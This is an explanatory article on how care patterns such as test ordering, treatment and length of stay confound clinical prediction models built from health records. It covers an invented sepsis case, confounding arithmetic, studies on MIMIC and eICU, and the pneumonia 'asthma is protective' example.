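# Confounding by indication and measurement intensity in health records: how care patterns mislead clinical prediction models

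## What does a health record contain besides the patient's illness?

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's measurements, diagnoses, orders, treatments and notes, which hospital staff fill in while they look after the patient. Researchers later use large collections of these records to build clinical prediction models, which estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death in hospital, from a patient's record. Staff don't collect the data for this purpose. They order a test because something worries them, give a drug because they think the patient needs it, and write things down when they have time. According to *Estimating summary statistics for electronic health record laboratory data* (2018), the data represent clinicians' observations of the patient and actions on the patient, "rather than the patient".

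Four quantities tend to rise and fall together in health records. Severity is how ill the patient is. Intervention intensity is how much treatment the patient receives, such as drugs to raise blood pressure, ventilation or surgery. Measurement intensity is how many tests and observations staff record per unit of time. Length of stay is the time from admission to discharge or death. The care process is everything clinicians and hospitals decide during that time, including what they order, measure, give and write down, and when. Because sicker patients usually get more care of every kind, a model can predict well by detecting the care instead of the illness.

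### One patient, one day

An invented patient, a 70-year-old woman, arrives at the emergency department at eight in the morning with a fever, a racing pulse and low blood pressure. The doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Her care that day roughly follows the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026).

At 8:20 the doctor orders blood cultures, to look for bacteria, and a lactate test. Lactate builds up in the blood when the circulation is failing, and the patient's level is high, at 4.2 mmol/L. The result describes her blood, but its presence in the record also shows that a doctor suspected something was wrong. A man in the next bay with a broken wrist also has lactate in his blood, but his record has no lactate result because nobody saw a reason to test.

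*The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes four example patients, two with lactate values (4.2 and 1.1) and two who never had the test. Most models need an entry in every cell, so analysts often enter a code such as −1 for untested patients. The −1 records only that no one ordered the test, so the "lactate" column now also contains the ordering decision. A missingness indicator, a yes-or-no input for whether staff did the test, gives the model the same information explicitly.

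The time stamp on an antibiotic is a rough record of how likely and how dangerous the doctor thought the infection was. For a patient who may be in septic shock, meaning sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) recommends antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour of recognition. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, it recommends investigating quickly and treating within three hours if the concern persists. If infection looks unlikely, it recommends holding off and continuing to monitor the patient. The timing also depends on the year, because guidelines change. Kathryn Pendleton, who directs a medical intensive care unit, told CHEST Physician that the 2026 guidelines had "backed off a bit" from insisting on the first hour. Some patients will now have different records from equally sick patients treated before the change.

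Fluids do not raise an older patient's blood pressure enough, so her team starts norepinephrine, a drug that tightens the blood vessels. For patients 65 and over, the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) suggests an initial target of 60 to 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure. The team raises the dose until she reaches that range, then adjusts it to keep her there. At noon her charted pressure is 64, which reflects the team's choice of target and dose as well as her circulation.

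By early afternoon she is in intensive care, with a line in an artery for continuous blood pressure readings and repeat lactate tests to guide her fluids. Her measurement intensity has jumped, partly because of her condition and partly because the treatment itself needs monitoring. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a real patient whose temperature readings after a cardiac arrest cluster at the start of the intensive care stay, because staff were deliberately controlling the temperature. Nurses' charting also reflects their worry. An early warning system called CONCERN, which Shahin and colleagues cite, predicts deterioration from patterns in how nurses document their surveillance.

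The next morning she is better, but the consultant keeps her in the unit for another night, perhaps because she still needs a little norepinephrine or because the ward has no bed. In either case, the record shows one more night in the unit and another day of hourly vital signs that she would not have had on the ward.

### The causal diagram

Epidemiologists draw situations like this as causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to what it directly affects. The one for hospital records has these arrows:

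- Severity → treatment, measurement, length of stay and the outcome.
- Treatment → the outcome, later severity and later measurements.
- Hospital habits → treatment, measurement, length of stay, and through them the outcome.

Hospital habits cover protocols, staffing, equipment and local custom. The hospital is also linked to severity, because a referral centre and a small rural hospital admit different patients. In the diagram that Shahin and colleagues use, the hospital therefore affects the record in two ways, through which patients it admits and through what its staff order.

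The diagram has a separate copy of each variable for every hour, and its arrows only run forward in time, so it contains no cycles. Severity at nine o'clock leads to treatment at ten, which changes severity at eleven, which changes the next dose.

Severity is the one variable in the diagram that nobody ever records. Staff and researchers infer it, and what they infer it from includes the care. APACHE IV, a widely used intensive care score, estimates a patient's chance of dying from data on the first 24 hours. Its inputs are physiological measurements, chronic illnesses, the admission diagnosis and treatments given, according to Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018), in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*. So even the standard yardstick for severity has some treatment in it. (Whether a cleverer analysis could separate the two is a question that Shahin and colleagues answer, for records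 alone, mostly in the negative.)

### Confounders, proxies and informative observation

Confounding is the distortion of an apparent effect by a common cause. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (2025), a primer for stroke researchers, gives the example that people who carry cigarette lighters have more strokes. Smoking is the confounder because it leads people to carry lighters and also causes strokes.

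Carrying a lighter is a proxy for smoking. A proxy can be an excellent predictor without causing the outcome. An insurer could predict strokes better by knowing who carries a lighter, but confiscating the lighters would not prevent any strokes. Similarly, the number of lactate tests in a hospital record is a proxy for the severity of illness. Researchers who lack data on a confounder can adjust for a proxy instead, but this removes the distortion only to the extent that the proxy tracks the confounder.

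Confounding by indication arises when the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. Doctors give norepinephrine to patients whose circulation is failing, and these patients die more often. Invented figures for 1,000 patients illustrate how large the distortion can get.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less ill | 80 | 4 (5%) | 720 | 72 (10%) |
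| Severely ill | 180 | 72 (40%) | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| All patients | 260 | 76 (29%) | 740 | 82 (11%) |

In both severity groups the drug lowers the death rate. Across all patients, those who got it died at well over twice the rate of those who did not, since most of them were severely ill to begin with. If severity is the only confounder, the remedy is to take the death rate at each level of severity *s* and average over everybody, not only over the people whom doctors chose to treat:

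$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{drug})) = \sum_s P(\text{death} \mid \text{drug}, s)\,P(s)$$

The "do" refers to a hypothetical case in which every patient gets the drug. With 800 less ill and 200 severely ill patients, the calculation gives a death rate of 12% if all receive the drug and 18% if none do.

The formula requires *s*, which may not be in the record. Doctors choose treatments based on the prognosis they expect for each patient. Because this is an individual judgment in the doctor's mind, *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data* (2018), a reporting guideline for drug studies, describes the degree of this confounding as difficult to assess. If a doctor noticed mottled skin but did not record it, no adjustment can use that observation.

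A variable linked to both treatment and outcome is not always a confounder. *A Second Chance to Get Causal Inference Right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2019) gives the example of smoking in pregnancy. Birthweight is strongly associated with both the mother's smoking and the infant's death, so an automatic procedure would adjust for it. But smoking itself lowers birthweight. After adjustment, low-birthweight babies of smokers appear to survive better than those of non-smokers, which makes smoking look protective. Adjusting for our patient's noon blood pressure when estimating the effect of a drug she started at nine would be the same mistake. Analysts cannot identify such variables from the data alone and must also know the order of causes.

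Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, distinguish informative presence, where a patient's health affects whether a value is recorded at all, from informative observation, where it affects the timing and frequency of measurement. In their example, one intensive care patient has many more blood glucose readings than another, probably because that patient's glucose is much higher and less stable. Here, "informative observation" covers any case where whether, when or how often staff measure something depends on the patient's health.

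### Forecasting and deciding

The table above gives two figures for the risk of death of a patient on norepinephrine, 29% and 12%, and the right one depends on the question. If a manager wants to know how many of the patients now on the drug will die, the answer is 29%, even though severity influenced who received it. Somebody deciding whether patients should get the drug needs to compare 12% with 18%. Hernán and colleagues call the first task prediction and the second counterfactual prediction. Their example of why the distinction matters is that a previous hospital stay predicts death among patients with heart failure, "but nobody would suggest that we stop hospitalizing people".

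A forecast can legitimately use information about the care process. A hospital planning its beds, or a family asking what usually happens to patients like this one, wants the best available estimate under current care. Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, defend this position against colleagues who had called non-causal models possibly futile or harmful. They argue that the aim is to estimate an individual's probability of the outcome, whether or not the predictors cause it. Sisk and colleagues go further and treat measurement patterns as an opportunity, since they let a model use clinical judgement that no one wrote down. Which tests clinicians order does predict outcomes, sometimes better than the test results do.

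The defence holds only while care stays the same. van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2024), in *From algorithms to action*, point out that an ordinary prediction model estimates the chance of an outcome assuming that doctors will keep making the same treatment decisions as before. van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, specify that for models that ignore treatment started after the forecast, the proportion of patients who go on to start treatment must be similar to that in the original data in every subgroup defined by the predictors.

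The usual measures of a model's quality cannot detect a breach of this condition. AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log loss averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, so it penalizes confident errors heavily. A patient who dies after a forecast of 90% adds about 0.1 to the sum, and one who dies after a forecast of 10% adds 2.3. Calibration is the agreement between forecasts and frequencies, such as whether about 20 in 100 patients given a 20% risk of death die. Researchers usually compute all three on patients held back from training, who come from the same hospital and had the same sort of care, so a model that relies on doctors' reactions scores no worse for it.

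These models can go wrong in three uses for which people often want them. One is choosing treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues imagine a model that correctly predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing lung tumours. A doctor who reads this as a reason to withhold radiotherapy would harm them, because fast-growing tumours respond better to it. A less obvious version of the error affects scores used to decide who starts preventive drugs. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) observe in *Treatment Drop-in* that offering treatment to people at high risk assumes the score gives their risk without treatment. QRISK3, a British score for heart attack and stroke, came from data in which some people began taking statins during follow-up. Van Geloven and colleagues note that, if statins work, its figures are lower than the untreated risk. A doctor who mistakes them for the untreated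 risk may treat too few people. The doctor needs a prediction under intervention, which estimates what would happen if this patient did or did not get the treatment.

Early warning is another example. At ten in the morning, a model could easily have flagged the invented patient because her record already contained blood cultures, a lactate order and an antibiotic. But her doctor had by then suspected sepsis for well over an hour. At five past eight, when a warning might have been useful, the model would have had little more than her temperature, pulse and blood pressure.

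Transportability, meaning whether a model performs as well at another hospital or in another period, is doubtful for any model that relies on local habits. If one hospital tests lactate only in patients who worry the staff and another tests everyone on arrival, the same order means different things. Using a model can also make its inputs less reliable. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, uses synthetic data to show that the pattern of missing values may change once clinicians learn which variables drive the prediction.

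### Two public databases

Much of the research on these problems uses two collections of American intensive care records, open to researchers who complete a training course and sign a data use agreement. One of them, MIMIC, comes from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The version that Johnson and colleagues describe covers 2008 to 2019 and has 73,181 intensive care stays. Hospital admissions that included intensive care lasted 11.0 days on average and 11.6% ended in death, compared with 4.5 days and 2.1% for all hospital admissions in the database, so severity and length of stay are associated even in the summary statistics. The current release has about 94,000 intensive care stays, according to *M3* (2026), a paper on exploring clinical data with language models.

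The eICU database holds 200,859 stays from 2014 and 2015 at 208 hospitals across the United States, so it is a natural place to test a model built in Boston. Record-keeping varies among these hospitals, and Pollard and colleagues found drug infusion data for only 152 of them (73%). At the other 56, a patient on norepinephrine may have no infusion recorded, and a model that counts a blank entry as "not treated" will be wrong about that patient.

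## How much can be predicted from the care alone?

To estimate how much of a model's accuracy could come from the care process, researchers can withhold patients' test results and vital signs and give the model only a list of what staff did: which tests they ordered, how often and at what hour, and sometimes which drugs they gave. Across a whole hospital, such a list predicts deaths almost as well as the full record. Within intensive care, where every patient gets a lot of attention, it does noticeably worse.

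### The hour of the test

In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients who had visited two large Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006 as inpatients, outpatients or emergency cases, and checked who was alive three years later. For 233 of 272 kinds of laboratory test, patients with an order on file had different odds of survival from patients without one, after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients with an order usually had lower odds of survival, but for 22 tests they had higher odds. These included cholesterol and prostate tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

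The researchers then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the patient's previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, at least one of the two improved on prediction from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of these (68%). For example, 85.4% of patients with a normal white blood cell count at four in the morning survived three years, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at four in the afternoon. The patients doctors see in the middle of the night are mostly sick, so the hour of a test indicates the doctor's concern regardless of the result. Survival differed even more with the gap between tests. It was 78.9% after a normal count taken less than a day after the previous one, and 95.3% after a high count taken at least a year after.

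This is easy to overinterpret because the sample mixes clinic visitors with hospital inpatients, and a blood test at four in the morning mostly identifies the inpatients. When Agniel and colleagues controlled for the setting, some but not all of the association with the hour disappeared. Their models were also deliberately simple, using one kind of test at a time, whereas a doctor would look at dozens of results together. For some tests, including lactate and troponin (a marker of heart damage), the result was more predictive than the timing. Perhaps nearly everyone who has these tests is already suspected of having something serious, so the timing adds less information.

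### Forty-three million hospital bills

A hospital bill shows that a blood count was done but not its result. In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used this to separate clinicians' actions from test results. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals, using demographic data, details available at admission and the charges from the first day. The charges cover treatment as well as measurement. Their sample bill for a heart attack patient includes two troponin tests, two blood cultures, a lactate test, a blood thinner, a diuretic and a bed with heart monitoring.

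The networks reached an AUROC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a stay of a week or more and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Published models with access to the full record, including results and doctors' notes, had reached 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77.

The two sets of figures come from different patients, so the gaps between them are only a rough guide. The full-record models came from two hospitals and had 24 hours of data on every patient. The billing models had data only from the calendar day of admission, which was half an hour for a patient who arrived at 11:30 at night, so a fairer test would probably have narrowed the gap. But the 0.89 reflects patients' age as well as their care, and models with only demographic and provider details already captured most of the signal.

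Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a model of this kind as looking over the clinician's shoulder. Suppose a doctor orders a test because she suspects a disease with a poor prognosis, and the normal result reassures her. A model that relies on the order may still rate the patient as high risk. She may then order more tests to find out why, and those orders could raise the predicted risk further. The group therefore wanted new models to beat its results before being used to guide decisions about individual patients.

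The group also found that a network trained on all admissions did worse on heart attack patients than one trained only on heart attack patients. They attribute this to the fact that the same action can mean different things in different contexts. For example, a troponin test is routine for a patient who came in with chest pain, but it is a warning sign in a patient who came in for a hip operation.

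### Orders and results from the same patients

A 2026 analysis of MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, made the comparison within a single set of patients. It covered 305,732 admissions from across the hospital, of which about a fifth included intensive care and 2.3% ended in death. The analysts trained gradient-boosted decision trees, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on three sets of inputs: laboratory results and vital signs, test-ordering patterns, and both. These are the AUROCs on about 45,000 admissions that they had held back from training:

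| Outcome | Results and vital signs | Ordering patterns | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.932 | 0.905 | 0.934 |
| Sepsis | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.882 | 0.835 | 0.888 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.705 | 0.702 | 0.705 |

When comparing a patient who died with one who survived, the model with test results ranked the pair wrongly 6.8% of the time. The error rate was 9.5% with ordering patterns alone and 6.6% with both. Test results helped most for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, where they cut the error rate from 16.5% to 11.8%. Neither kind of information predicted readmission well, presumably because readmission depends on a lot that happens after discharge.

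The analysts checked several ordinary explanations for why ordering patterns predicted death so well, including that people with chronic diseases have more tests and also die more often. But among patients with no chronic disease on the Charlson index, a standard score for serious long-term conditions, ordering patterns predicted death slightly better than in the whole group, at 0.912. They did worst, at 0.851, among patients with the highest scores. This check is weaker than it appears because many people in the group without chronic disease probably had conditions that the data missed. That group made up 84% of the test admissions, and only 6.4% of the full cohort had diabetes recorded, which is low for hospital patients with a median age of 61.

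Staffing is a less likely explanation, because ordering patterns predicted death similarly well whenever patients were admitted. The AUROC was 0.901 for daytime admissions and 0.916 for night admissions, and 0.910 on weekdays and 0.892 at weekends.

A more serious worry is that the care helps define the outcome. Doctors cannot diagnose most kidney injuries without measuring creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear, and researchers usually identify sepsis in records partly from antibiotics. When the analysts removed creatinine orders from the inputs, the AUROC for kidney injury fell only from 0.835 to 0.833. Removing the antibiotic indicators lowered the AUROC for sepsis more, from 0.913 to 0.897. So the inputs that overlap with the definitions directly account for only a little of the performance, although doctors who suspect sepsis order many other things too, and a model can infer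 the suspicion from those orders.

The analysts also tried a recurrent neural network, which processes events in sequence, on the number of measurements in every four-hour block. It scored 0.006 higher than the simpler summaries of testing frequency when predicting death, and no higher for the other outcomes. Most of the signal seems to come from how much staff tested, and little from the detailed sequence.

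### What the small gain means

Adding ordering patterns to the results raised the AUROC for death by only 0.002, probably because both reflect severity and so carry much of the same information.

The test results in the table are clearly useful, since they beat the ordering patterns on every outcome. The small gain also doesn't show that the combined model relies only on care. When two inputs overlap this much, a model can rely on either or on a mixture and score about the same. Two models with identical AUROCs could therefore behave very differently if the hospital changed its testing habits.

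The analysts calculated Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the inputs, to see which inputs their sepsis model was using. Among patients with abnormal results and heavy testing, ordering patterns accounted for 40.6% of the prediction and results for 30.3%. Among patients with normal results and light testing, the shares were 17.8% and 42.1%. The model evidently used both. The exact percentages are less reliable, because how a tree-based model weights overlapping inputs is partly accidental.

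How much the ordering patterns and the results overlap also depends on the method. With logistic regression, a simpler technique that adds up weighted inputs, ordering patterns alone predicted sepsis better than the results did (0.902 against 0.897), and adding them to the results raised the AUROC for kidney injury from 0.846 to 0.865. Adding the orders improved the boosted trees less, probably because the trees had already extracted more information from the results.

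Another reason to expect a small gain is that blanks in a table of results, like the −1 codes for lactate, show who had which test unless analysts disguise them. The comparison may therefore be closer to one between orders alone and orders plus results.

Missing test results can be very informative. Sim, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Informative Presence*, studied a commercial early warning score on the general wards of a Korean hospital. Several of them work for the company that makes the score. Lactate was missing for over 80% of patients who did not deteriorate and for 7% of those who did. The score replaces a missing test with a normal value, in effect treating the doctor's decision not to order it as a sign that the result would have been normal. When the researchers instead used statistical estimates of the missing results, the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.827.

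In a separate experiment, Sim and colleagues trained one model on age and five vital signs, and another on the same inputs plus a yes-or-no entry for whether staff had ordered laboratory tests. The extra entry raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. Some of that gain may have come from the entry helping to identify the department, since about 64% of the cases were in obstetrics and gynaecology and the rest in internal medicine.

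### Less to go on in intensive care

In *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) studied 23,426 intensive care patients from an older release of MIMIC, all of whom had an arterial line at some point. Predicting death within the next 12 hours from counts of measurements and gaps in charting gave an AUROC of 0.76. Clinical values gave 0.85, and combining the two gave 0.86, which was not a statistically significant gain over values alone.

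A preregistered study from 2026 found something similar for sepsis. Its authors suspected that sepsis models mostly learn how intensively clinicians are treating patients, and they set thresholds for testing this before accessing the data. In 65,241 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV, their main model scored 0.660 using only measures of care intensity, below the 0.70 threshold, although boosted trees scored 0.729. Removing those measures from the full model lowered its score by only 0.003. They concluded that, at this hospital, sepsis models detect real biological signal.

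The modest performance of care intensity alone supports that conclusion. The loss of 0.003 is weaker evidence, because overlapping inputs would produce the same small loss even in a model that relied heavily on care. In an exploratory repeat of the analysis on the 208 hospitals of the eICU database, the loss was 0.076.

These figures seem hard to reconcile with the 0.912 that ordering patterns achieved for sepsis across the whole hospital. The studies used different inputs and definitions, which may explain part of the difference, but the choice of patients probably explains more. On an ordinary ward, testing distinguishes patients in trouble from those nobody is worried about. In intensive care, staff are worried about everyone, and even patients who are doing well have their blood pressure charted every hour.

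Measurement counts also reflect things other than illness. After adjusting for severity scores and other characteristics, Shi and colleagues estimated that white patients had 34.2 blood pressure readings in their first day, Black patients 32.8 and Hispanic patients 32.4. The differences are small, but a model that treats frequent measurement as a sign of danger could rate Black and Hispanic patients as slightly less ill than equally sick white patients.

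The value of care patterns also depends on when the model has to make its prediction. In *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* (2021), Singh, Sato and Ohkuma added missingness indicators to neural networks that already had the clinical values. When the networks had a patient's entire record, the indicators improved AUROC by 1.2% to 7.7%, with the largest gain for length of stay. For hourly sepsis prediction, the network without the indicators did slightly better. The indicators helped to catch some cases earlier but also caused more false alarms.

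### Uncertainty among the most heavily tested

The 2026 ordering-pattern analysis also examined how well the combined model expressed its uncertainty, using conformal prediction. Instead of a single forecast, this method gives a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. The analyst first applies the model to patients whose outcomes are known and scores how badly each forecast missed. A common score is one minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. The analyst then finds the cut-off *q* below which about 90% of the scores fall. For a new patient *x*, the set contains every outcome *y* that would score no worse than the cut-off:

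$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - \hat{p}(y \mid x) \le q\,\}$$

The set might contain only "survives" for a patient whose prospects are clear, and both "survives" and "dies" for a doubtful case. A set with both outcomes reflects the uncertainty but isn't much help.

The 90% target is an average over all patients, and the analysis met it almost exactly. But when the analysts divided patients into quarters by how much testing they had, the prediction sets for death contained the true outcome for 99.2% of the least tested quarter and only 74.1% of the most tested. For sepsis, the figures were 99.1% and 75.0%. Nearly all lightly tested patients survive, so the model is seldom wrong about them, and their high coverage offsets the errors among other patients. Coverage for death was also low in the oldest quarter of patients, at 81.3%, but no group defined by age, sex, race or insurance had coverage as low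 as the most tested quarter.

A separate cut-off for each quarter brought coverage back to between 89% and 91% for all four outcomes, but it does not make the model better at predicting who will die. Raising coverage among heavily tested patients means giving more of them a prediction set containing both answers, so a doctor would at least know that the forecast was uncertain.

### How closely the four quantities move together

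Prediction studies show that care patterns contain information about outcomes, but not how strongly severity, treatment, measurement and length of stay are related to one another. Direct evidence on those relationships is less complete.

*A descriptive study of routine laboratory testing in intensive care unit* (Allyn, Devineau and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of severity and testing, analysed 138,734 stays in the eICU database. Patients in the top quarter of APACHE severity scores had about 59% more blood chemistry tests per day than those in the bottom quarter, after adjustment for diagnosis, age, type of unit and other factors. Some of this difference may arise because frequent testing raises the score, since APACHE uses the worst values from the first day and more tests give more chances to find a bad one.

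Severity was far from the only influence on how often patients were tested. Patients with an arterial catheter, which makes drawing blood easy, had about 35% more chemistry tests, and patients in teaching hospitals had about 20% more. Diagnosis could matter more than any of these. People with a diabetic emergency had over twice as many chemistry tests per day as people admitted after a cardiac arrest, because their blood must be checked repeatedly while insulin and fluids take effect. Yet their odds of dying in the unit were about 95% lower. A model that treated test counts as a measure of danger would greatly overestimate these patients' risk.

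Shu and Li (2026), in *Nursing intensity trajectory patterns and clinical outcomes in intensive care units*, compared severity with several kinds of care in 7,334 MIMIC-IV patients who spent at least a week in intensive care. They measured severity with the SOFA score for organ failure on the first day. Its rank correlation, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.375 with organ support such as ventilation and blood pressure drugs, but only 0.152 with how often nurses charted. The higher correlation is partly due to overlap between the measures, because SOFA gives points for blood pressure drugs.

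Shu and Li take the weak correlations as a sign that care intensity is largely independent of initial severity. This is doubtful because almost all patients who stay a week are very ill (99.5% were on a ventilator), and correlations shrink when patients are similar. The change in care intensity over the week was more informative. Among patients whose care intensity fell quickly, 9.6% died and the median stay was 8.7 days. Among those whose care intensity rose late in the week, 39.3% died and the median stay was 16.6 days. The two groups had similar first-day SOFA scores (8.2 and 9.1), but those scores cannot reflect later changes, and staff who step up treatment late in the week are probably responding to a patient who has got worse.

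A 2019 study of trauma patients, *Bedside-measurement of serum cholinesterase activity predicts patient morbidity*, found moderately strong correlations, from 0.47 to 0.56, between four severity scores and days in intensive care. Trauma patients may not be typical, however.

Testing and length of stay are harder to compare because the result depends on whether one counts total tests or tests per day. In 2013, *Laboratory routine in the ICU* reported a correlation of 0.81 between a patient's total number of tests and length of stay. This is expected, since a patient who stays three times as long would have about three times as many tests at the same daily rate. The study found no correlation between tests and APACHE II scores, but with 48 patients it could easily have missed a real link with severity.

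Two papers that measure care per unit of time report opposite patterns. *EHRWorld* (2026), which describes a dataset for training a model to simulate hospital stays, reports that patients with more recorded events per unit of time often stay longer. *ClinEnv* (2026), which turns MIMIC-IV admissions into test cases for AI agents, finds that the density of clinical decisions falls as the recorded timeline gets longer, with a correlation of −0.365. These findings may be compatible, because the first counts every recorded event and the second counts only decisions. A patient in a third week of intensive care can have blood drawn every morning and vital signs charted every hour while doctors make few changes to treatment.

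## Why can a model learn that a danger is safe or a treatment harmful?

Care is a sign of illness, but it also changes the patient's outcome. If a treatment works well enough, patients with a dangerous condition can die less often than patients without the condition, and a model trained on both groups' records will learn that the condition is protective.

Suppose a condition kills 20% of patients who go untreated and 6% of those who get treatment. Doctors know it is dangerous and treat 90% of the people who have it. Out of 1,000 such patients, 54 of the 900 treated and 20 of the 100 untreated will die, so the death rate in the records is:

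$$0.9 \times 6\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 7.4\%$$

If 10% of other patients die, the condition seems to lower the risk of death, although untreated patients with the condition face twice the risk that other patients do. This reversal depends on the share of patients with the condition who are treated. The condition looks protective only if doctors treat more than about 71% of them. At a hospital that treated 60%, 11.6% of patients with the condition would die, so it would look dangerous.

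The 7.4% forecast is correct under current care. It becomes dangerous when somebody uses it to decide who can go without treatment, because 200 of the 1,000 patients would then die instead of 74. Collecting more records from the same hospital would only make the 7.4% estimate more precise. A model given data on who was treated might learn both death rates, but a model that runs at admission must predict before treatment starts.

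### The asthma rule

The best-known real case comes from a 1990s project in Pittsburgh that aimed to cut costs by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model on the records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Because all of these patients had been in hospital, the researchers had to assume, as they acknowledged, that anyone with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have tested this assumption, but they considered it unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

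One of the eight methods learned simple rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk. One set of rules in the paper labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died. This met the clinicians' requirement that about 99% of low-risk patients should survive. But the test patients had also been in hospital, so the result could not show how they would have done at home.

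*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The paper's explanation is that patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used this rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people who most needed to stay.

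The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. It could have corrected the networks' asthma error, for example by retraining them without asthma patients, but it worried about similar errors that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues suggest pregnancy as a hypothetical example, since pregnant women with pneumonia may also get especially aggressive treatment. The logistic regression model had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

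The explanation is plausible, although Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care. People with asthma may also have sought help sooner, or doctors may have admitted them with milder pneumonia. Either would produce the same rule even if asthma protected no one.

The project later used better data. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) studied 2,287 patients, including some whom doctors had treated at home. They predicted not only death but also severe complications and admission to intensive care for respiratory failure, cardiac or respiratory arrest, or shock, because doctors consider more than the risk of death when deciding where to treat someone. This broader outcome also makes the asthma problem less likely, because a patient whom intensive care rescues from respiratory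 failure now counts as having had a bad outcome. However, the outcome now depends partly on doctors' decisions about whom to admit to intensive care.

### One curve for each input

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 1990s records with a generalized additive model, which gives every input its own curve and adds up the results:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

Here *p* is the probability of death, and each curve *f* shows how one input raises or lowers the risk when the others stay the same. The researchers also let the model include a few pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. Its AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, which averages many decision trees. So on these data, they got a model they could read without giving up accuracy.

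The model again learned that asthma was protective. It also learned that a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease was protective, which the original team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. In a later analysis of the same database, the odds of death were 20% lower for patients with asthma, 18% lower for those with chronic lung disease and more than 30% lower for those with chest pain. A history of asthma would lower a predicted 11% risk of dying to about 9%.

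An analyst who finds a curve like this can delete or redraw it, but has to rely on medical knowledge because the records do not contain the correct curve. The corrected model will probably score slightly worse on patients held back from training, because the asthma patients among them did die less often. A team that chose its model by AUROC alone would therefore tend to keep the error.

### Jumps at round numbers and curves that run backwards

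For a measurement such as creatinine, the shape of the risk curve can suggest where doctors start treatment. *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2022) described two patterns in four datasets: a sudden jump in risk near a round number that doctors use as a threshold, and a risk of death that falls as the measurement gets worse. The published version, *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025), explains how treatment could produce both.

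The risk in the records is a mixture of the risks with and without treatment. If π(*x*) is the share of patients whom doctors treat at level *x* of some blood marker, then:

$$\text{risk}(x) = \pi(x)\,\text{risk}_{\text{treated}}(x) + (1-\pi(x))\,\text{risk}_{\text{untreated}}(x)$$

Suppose the untreated risk rises steadily from 10% at a level of 2 to 40% at a level of 5, and the treated risk is 15% at every level. Treatment then lowers the risk for everyone above 2.5. If all doctors wait until 4 because it is an easy number to remember, the recorded risk climbs to almost 30% just below 4 and then drops to 15%. If they follow the threshold loosely, so that the share treated rises gradually from none at 3 to everyone at 5, the recorded risk peaks at about 23% and then falls gradually to 15%. Patients with the highest levels then appear safer than those in the middle.

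Lengerich and colleagues simulated eight situations of this kind, combining four kinds of treatment benefit with a threshold applied strictly or loosely. They then looked for the same curve shapes in real records. They built their additive models from decision trees, which can learn abrupt steps that smoother methods round off. To test for a jump, they replaced the step with a straight line and measured how much worse the curve fitted the observed deaths. To find reversals, they looked for places where a curve rose and then fell. They ignored dips, which usually mark the healthy range.

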